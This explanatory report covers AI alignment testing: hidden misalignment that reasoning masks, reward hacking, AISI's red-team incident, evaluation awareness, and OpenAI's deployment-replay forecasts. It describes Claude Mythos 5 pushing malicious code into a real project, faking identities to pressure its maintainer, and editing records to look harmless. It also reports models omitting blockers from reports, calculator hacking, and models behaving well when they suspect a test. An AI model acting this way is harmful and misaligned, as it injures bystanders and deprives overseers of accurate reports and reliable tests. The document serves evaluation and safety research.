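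This agreement is less independent than it may seem, because Kaplan took the readings with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything. The readings confirm that training changed how the model responds when it answers without reasoning, but they do not show what happens inside the model while it reasons, so they cannot predict the answer it will give after reasoning.

The readings also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift caused by harmful advice, but it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. Someone who relied on the raw reading could have rejected a harmless update. Chance in training also affects the readings. On some traits, two versions trained on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the full shift.

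Internal readings are therefore most useful alongside a behavioral test and a comparison model trained on harmless data. They require access to the model's activations, which customers using a closed model through an API do not have. In this experiment, those customers could have learned much the same thing from the answers alone if the provider let them switch reasoning off.

### How little reasoning it took

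A short stretch of reasoning removed much of the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. For the 75% version, drift on self-interest fell from 20.9 points with no reasoning to 4.7 points after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, although the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. For the 100% version, the same amount of reasoning cut the drift from 39.8 points to 20.4.

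This experiment also exposed a weakness in the main one, which had discarded replies that ran out of tokens and repeated the question. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, the 75% version showed a small but detectable drift of 4.4 points. The replies with the longest reasoning may have had the worst answers, in which case discarding them made the model look slightly better than it was.

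The content of the reasoning seems to matter, but perhaps not all of the effect depends on it. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the 75% version's drift was 14.9 points, compared with 22.9 with nothing before the answer and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The benefit of the dots is uncertain, because only one of four comparisons between meaningless filler and no reasoning showed a difference too large to attribute to chance.

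One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it does not reason. Another is that reasoning restores the effect of the model's original safety training. Training on the same advice with reasoning included would help distinguish the two, because under the first explanation, the drift should then also appear when the model reasons. Part of the effect also comes from the scale's upper limit. Reasoning raised even the 0% version's aligned share from 84% to 97%, which leaves little room for differences to show, but this could not hide a drift of 30 points.

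The evidence does not suggest that Qwen was planning bad behavior and hiding it. When Kaplan had the classifier also judge the reasoning, misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version. The opposite was more common in the 100% version, where aligned reasoning preceded a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies. This check was rough because nobody had validated the classifier on reasoning.

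### A model that behaved well only in chat

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which Kaplan summarizes, reports behavior closer to concealment. A model learned to cheat in coding tasks, collecting training rewards without doing the work properly. It then became misaligned on six tests that went well beyond cheating, including ones for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. In 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, misaligned reasoning came before an acceptable final answer.

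The researchers then gave the model further safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterward it looked aligned in chat tests but was still misaligned when it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of only answering questions. The chat tests still measured its chat behavior accurately, but they no longer showed how it behaved elsewhere, because the training had corrected the model on the same kind of prompt that the tests used.

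OpenAI used a sycophancy score both to train and to test GPT-5, which carries a similar risk. To tell a general improvement from a narrow one, a developer needs to test the model in a format that the training did not use, such as a long task with tools if the model was trained on short conversations.

Reading the model's reasoning would help only while it remained informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, but this did not mean that it took fewer.

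### Individual traits behind a steady total

Averaging over many traits can hide drift even when a test uses the right setting. Before the main experiments, Kaplan tested seven traits on Qwen with reasoning on. The overall aligned share of the 100% version changed by −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.4), which was no clear sign of drift. But self-interest had worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16.

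If the seven traits counted equally and the other five stayed the same, losses of 18 and 16 points would lower the total by about 5 points, too little for that test to distinguish from chance. A longer test would have narrowed the interval, but the total would still have understated the damage to the two traits that changed.

Picking the two traits that moved most out of seven tends to overstate how much each one moved, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both and tested them again. The loss on self-interest shrank to 12 points but remained clear. The loss on oversight was 17 points with reasoning off but only about 3 points with reasoning on, which could have been noise.

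In November 2026, OpenAI reported similarly mixed results for a commercial product. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

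User ratings would be a poor way to find this fault. A user who is told that a task is finished, with no mention of the missing file, has no reason to complain until they find that the result is incomplete. OpenAI found the change with output-based tests because it had tests for that omission, but in April 2025 it had none for flattery.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. This changes the harness, so it may not help customers who run the models in their own software without similar instructions. As with Qwen's reasoning, the behavior testers find depends on the setup they choose.

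The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a developer whose scores only hold steady is losing ground because, as models improve, tests are likely to become more misleading and the models' work harder to oversee. This is plausible for models that can recognize a test, but it is based on an expectation about future tests rather than measurements of the tests used here.

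### Does a change matter if the answers do not show it?

Kaplan's result may not hold for larger models, because both models tested had only 8 to 9 billion weights. Chua and colleagues (2025) had trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on entirely harmful medical advice with reasoning off, and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. This agrees with Kaplan's result for 100% harmful data, where drift was visible with reasoning on or off. But Chua and colleagues trained models only on all-correct or all-harmful advice, so their experiment does not show whether reasoning would mask the effect of a smaller harmful share in a larger model. They also found much weaker effects in an 8-billion-weight model than in Qwen3-32B, so drift may be harder to mask in larger models.

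The training was also unrealistic, because no responsible company would knowingly fine-tune a model on data that is three-quarters harmful. Kaplan's evidence is much weaker for small amounts of contamination. When 7.5% of the answers were harmful, Qwen showed no drift on self-interest with reasoning on, and its power-seeking reading did not rise. At 25% with reasoning off, the 4.7-point drift could have been chance, though the model did give harmful answers to 8% of the medical questions. The experiment shows that reasoning can mask a large change, but it does not show that such changes are common in commercial models.

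The results of training on correct advice are a more realistic warning, because this training included nothing harmful and resembles what a company might do to build a medical assistant. With reasoning off, the 0% version of Qwen refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model. With reasoning on, the drop was only 9 points, which could be noise. Llama's 0% version refused 19 points less often. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and there were only 35 requests, but the 31-point drop is about 3.7 standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance.

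A harder objection is that drift that appears in a model's activations but not in its answers may harm nobody, because users receive only the answers. If an operator always ran the 75% version of Qwen with full reasoning, it would answer the self-interest questions nearly as well as the version trained on correct advice, so its behavior would barely have drifted.

Operators often reduce a model's reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, much as Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to shorten waits. Doing so could expose the hidden change without altering the weights. Anyone looking for the cause would probably suspect the new setting, even though the harmful training came first and the retrained model had passed its test.

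However, the amount of drift depends heavily on how far an operator reduces reasoning. With even 256 tokens of reasoning, the 75% version showed only about 5 points of drift, so a moderate cut would have exposed little. The main danger in these results is switching reasoning off altogether. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning on and off, and reporting how much reasoning the test allowed. For a company that fine-tunes a model, Kaplan also recommends a comparison with a second copy trained without the questionable data, since the ordinary effects of fine-tuning could otherwise look like harm or hide it.

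In one of Kaplan's experiments, the original Qwen received 100 harmful medical exchanges in its prompt, written as if it had given the answers itself. Its later answers showed no drift, with a bound of 2.5 points. Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, so the result doesn't show whether a long conversation full of bad advice would affect the same model with reasoning off. None of Kaplan's experiments included a model that hides drift on purpose, for instance by behaving better when it recognizes a test.

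## A red-team finding and its replays: the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. In later simulations of similar situations, newer Claude models attacked far less often but were more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, whether or not it is correct. It makes improvement hard to establish, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can score the same as one that always behaves well.

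### An attack the test was not designed to find

AISI was measuring what the models could do in a cyberattack, not whether they would respect limits. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* from August. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure their full ability, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

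In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to an open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code disguised as an ordinary contribution, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

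Nobody had told Mythos 5 either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly forbade the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, so these mistakes do not fully explain its conduct.

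A single run is enough to prove that a behavior is possible, which is the main strength of red teaming. AISI had never seen a model so clearly target real people with deception without specific prompting. But the exercise measured success by whether the protected data was found, and that measure would not have recorded an attack on a bystander. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It discovered the attack because its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network.

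### What the finding left unknown

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not entirely so, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the other actions were much less serious than the attack on the software project, so 21% is not the rate of such attacks.

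OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none. Those five averaged only about nine runs each. A model that took such actions as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without one.

Anthropic's records show that earlier Claude models had behaved comparably, although AISI called the behavior new. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million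 transcripts found no other case as severe.

Those transcripts came from red teaming, evaluations, training and other sources, so the result may not apply to customer use. AISI likewise saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but said it could not estimate how likely the behavior was in other settings.

### Replaying the attack

To learn why Mythos 5 had attacked, AISI researchers replayed the session from just before it submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They summarised the session up to that point, edited the summary and let the model continue from it. They first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the descriptions of real people. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Another model simulated the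 internet's responses, so none of the model's actions in the replays reached real people.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 prepared or attempted another harmful action against the maintainer in all 25 replays. When the researchers instead stopped and asked the model about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A test of only such questions would have given a reassuring result, even though the model continued the attack in the replays.

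An explicit ban had much more effect than the facts about the maintainer. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays. That is still a high failure rate for a direct ban, although operators would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% in a separate test with added evidence that the targets were real. Both sets of replays measure persistence in an attack already under way, not how often Mythos 5 would start one. XenoSpectrum reports that it attacked less when it recognized the harm early.

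Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Its reasons for this claim were poor. For example, it treated the project's instruction file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the target was planted, though many human developers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favored letting the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they could not confirm this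 without access to the training data. The replays also don't show whether the bad reasoning caused the attack or was only an excuse for it.

### The same scenarios for eight models

AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran each several times with eight models. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task, and the main reason for stopping short that appeared in the models' reasoning.

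| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
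| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Unlike the original incident, these results allow a comparison between versions. Mythos 5 attacked much more often than Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if an attack looked easier.

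None of the percentages is an estimate of how common the behavior is in ordinary use. Mythos 5's 60% applies to hard hacking challenges that begin after the permitted routes have failed, with the usual filters off. Ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet, involve none of these conditions.

### Better conduct or better recognition

Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models raised this possibility much more often. Their low attack rates could therefore mean that Anthropic had improved their conduct, or that they recognized the test and behaved well because of it. A simple formula shows why the attack rate alone cannot distinguish the two:

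observed attack rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Here a is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, r₁ is its attack rate in those runs, and r₀ is its attack rate in the others. The examples assume that a model never attacks when it recognizes the test, so r₁ is zero.

| | Recognizes the test (a) | Attacks when it does not (r₀) | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0% | 60% | 60% |
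| Newer model, better conduct only | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Newer model, better recognition only | 98.3% | 60% | 1% |
| Newer model, some of both | 80% | 5% | 1% |

Someone who relies on the newer model needs to know r₀, which is 1% in one case and 60% in another. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the decline, while AISI says it cannot rule out recognition as the cause.

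Recognition alone could explain the newer models' scores in the table only if it were very frequent. If their underlying conduct were as bad as that of Mythos 5, they would have to recognize the test in more than 98% of runs to score 1%. For a rough comparison, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.1, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 35% of transcripts. At that rate, a model with Mythos 5's underlying conduct would still attack in 39% of AISI's runs, whereas Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3%. But Anthropic's audits used different situations, and AISI's may have been easier to recognize. Some real improvement seems likely, though nobody can yet say how much.

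A model's written reasoning is also an uncertain measure of whether it recognizes a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of alignment, though it had raised the idea itself in only 2% of runs. It may have recognized some tests without writing that down, or the question may have prompted the thought.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack because it expects no victims, so its 32% attack rate could overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI ran this test before OpenAI released the model, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) presents the rise in attack rate over OpenAI's earlier models as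 its main finding. That rise, like the decline in Claude's rate, may partly reflect a change in what the models believed about the test. Such beliefs do little to excuse the attacks, however, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.

Several kinds of evidence could help show whether a low attack rate reflects better conduct or the model's recognition that it is being tested. The easiest method is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how artificial the scenario looked. A randomized experiment would provide stronger evidence. Evaluators could add cues that make the test easier to recognize in a random half of the runs, then measure how much the attack rate falls. A developer could also suppress the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and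 rerun the same scenarios. If the attack rate stayed near zero, better conduct would be the more likely explanation.

cheema argues that Anthropic's latest system card lacks this kind of evidence. Mythos 5.2 had a higher awareness score than its predecessors, at 43% of audit transcripts, but the card gives little indication of how far awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. More realistic tests would also help, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, for which the company measures how often models recognize a test.

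### Testing the whole system, repeatedly

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teamers focus too much on flaws in individual models and overlook how models interact with users and their surroundings. It proposes red teaming the whole system throughout development and use. The AISI incident supports this argument, since the harm depended on conditions that a test of the model alone would not have covered: open internet access, faulty instructions, a lack of live monitoring, and accounts that one agent left for another.

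AISI has since promised to monitor tests as they run and to require its testers to justify internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. These precautions protect bystanders, but they may make tests less realistic and therefore easier for models to recognize as tests.

Repeated testing also requires access to each new version. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's published results include Mythos 5.1, but an outside test after release cannot influence the decision to release the model. Repeating the same 100 scenarios would also be less informative for a model trained on similar ones.

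In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR examined the company's broader claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

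Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Similarly, Järviniemi and colleagues write that the company's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, each more capable model needs a new assessment, even if its scores on alignment tests have not changed.

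## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before release

Red teaming can show that a behavior is possible but not how common it is, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Deployment simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, addresses both problems. Before releasing a new model, the company has it respond to real user conversations with the previous model, then counts the bad responses.

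In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models. It predicted large increases and decreases in misbehavior better than a set of difficult prompts did. But its forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

### How the replay works

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
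2. The new model writes the next reply, replacing the one the old model gave.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. For each tracked kind, a language model with fixed instructions grades the replies. The share it flags becomes the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

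The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, from hateful content and help with violence to invented facts and false claims that work was finished.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 part of their study, filing their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes. They predicted that replay would give better forecasts than the previous model's rates, that it would also give better forecasts than difficult prompts, and that no new kind of misbehavior would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. They applied the method to the earlier releases only in retrospect.

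The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made only partly in advance. The researchers filed a first set in early March 2026, before the release, then improved their software and filed a revised set on April 20. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, but after the model had been in use for weeks.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

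OpenAI's usual safety tests contain real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues compared these difficult prompts with replay on nine categories of disallowed content across three upgrades, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of them, the real rate of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the difference was smaller, with replay correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

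Replay's lead on the large changes comes from only five cases. Three concern extremist content, where every model passed all the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. A test that every model passes has a real weakness, but harder prompts about extremism might have narrowed the gap.

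Difficult prompts also have a more basic limitation, because the real rate of a behavior depends on all traffic:

real rate = w·h + (1 − w)·o

Here w is the share of traffic that resembles the difficult prompts, h is the failure rate on that share, and o is the failure rate on everything else. Suppose w is 0.1%.

| | Failure rate on difficult prompts (h) | Failure rate on everything else (o) | Failures per 100,000 replies |
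|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 0.01% | 20 |
| New model | 5% | 0.03% | 35 |

The difficult prompts measure only h, so they would show the failure rate halving even though failures in real use had risen by 75%. The choice of prompts also tends to favor the new model, because a collection of older models' failures leaves out prompts that only the new model fails.

The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in real use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies.

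Williams and colleagues forecast real failure rates from scores on difficult prompts by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, close to the replay forecast of 12.0.

Difficult prompts are still better for comparing how models behave under pressure, or for ranking dangers too severe to ignore even if they are rare. A random sample of ordinary conversations may contain no such cases.

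### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given a correlation of 0.87 and the same median error of about 1.5-fold.

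The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
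| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the last three behaviors would become less common, but all three became more common.

The preregistered tests scored each forecast by

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast and q is the share of real replies that the grader flagged. The expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate, and it grows quickly when a forecast is much too low. The next table shows how often replay had the lower loss. Each p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were better.

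| Forecasts | Replay beat GPT-5.2's old rates | p-value | Replay beat difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| Revised in April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes in the data for the competing forecasts, both of which had made replay look worse. Because the researchers found the mistakes after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat replay's final advantage over difficult prompts as confirmed. Against the old rates, replay had the lower average loss only in the April revision, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

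Replay predicted the new rates more accurately than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The comparison on those 11 favors replay, however, because they were chosen for having changed, so a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong. OpenAI also cannot know before a release which categories will change that much.

### Why replay missed calculator hacking

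In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, or cheating to earn training rewards, and it first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was about 21 times too low.

An error like this can come from the simulated environment, which may differ from the real product, or from the older conversations, which may differ from those people have with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4:

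forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate in this second replay) × (rate in this second replay ÷ real rate)

The first ratio on the right shows the effect of using older conversations, since the model and the environment are the same in both replays. The second shows the effect of the environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5-fold. The older conversations therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

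The audit for new misbehavior did better. When the researchers applied it to a replay of GPT-5.1, it flagged calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have found the behavior before that release. This was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common, so the result gives little indication of how well the audit would find rarer misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new, as the researchers had predicted.

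### Whether models recognize a replay

Replayed conversations rarely look like tests. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in real, replayed and traditional test settings, then used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to look for signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

| Setting | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
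|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional alignment tests | About 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Traditional capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious features of the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions. Some real conversations also looked like tests because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

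Coding agents are harder to replay convincingly because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

In an experiment with about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared each simulated continuation with the real one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

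Later replays were less convincing. OpenAI reported that in a September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra, the judge chose the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the 0.76% figure is not directly comparable.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

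Outside evaluators cannot repeat OpenAI's test because AI companies keep their users' conversations private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether WildChat, a public dataset, could replace those private conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

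Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still informative. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

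Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll tested more models and found that hiding the reasoning had the largest effect on concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

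WildChat is a poor guide to how models behave as agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work. The size of the gap is uncertain, because that figure is hard to reconcile with the average 3.6-fold error they report across all eight misalignment categories.

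Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They checked the resulting ranking against one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models that both tests covered. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as how often a model invents facts, more than serious danger. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

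Even with good public data, outsiders need the company's help to check a forecast against real use. They also usually reach a model through the API, where ChatGPT-4o behaved very differently than it did on the website.

### What a replay cannot show

The new model writes only one reply, so it never influences what the user says next. In Kirgis and colleagues' simulated conversations, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 diverged mainly in the second half, after each model had helped to shape the conversation. A replay gives both models the same history, so it could understate such a difference. However, Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

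Users may also start asking for different things once they have a more capable model. The study measured GPT-5.4's real rates only from the 7th to the 21st day after release, so it could capture early changes in use but not later ones.

A test that ends before release also can't detect serving faults that begin afterward, like those that affected Claude in August 2025. Comparing the replay with later conversations might reveal such a fault, but only if it affected one of the tracked behaviors.

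Rates of misbehavior can change considerably even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. A forecast that is accurate in the second and third weeks may therefore be wrong a few months later.

The main study also excluded much of OpenAI's traffic: business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may choose temporary chats for their most sensitive conversations, where a bad reply could do the most harm.

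Even a large sample is likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

An accurate forecast also does not prove that the grader is right. The same grader produces both the forecast and the later count, so if it misses a subtle kind of lie, the two numbers can agree while both are too low. Sycophancy, which OpenAI's A/B test missed in April 2025, is not one of the 20 categories, so OpenAI would need the audit or another test to find it.

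### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published estimates of this kind as a pilot in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The company took them as a sign that the release was unlikely to cause very large increases in misbehavior, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking, which the estimates covered, then tripled, though it is not among the most concerning categories.

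OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) again included forecasts but called the method experimental and warned that it is sometimes significantly biased. It estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. In July, the equivalent estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000, although OpenAI expected about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. Most of the drop probably reflects changes in measurement rather than an improvement in the model.

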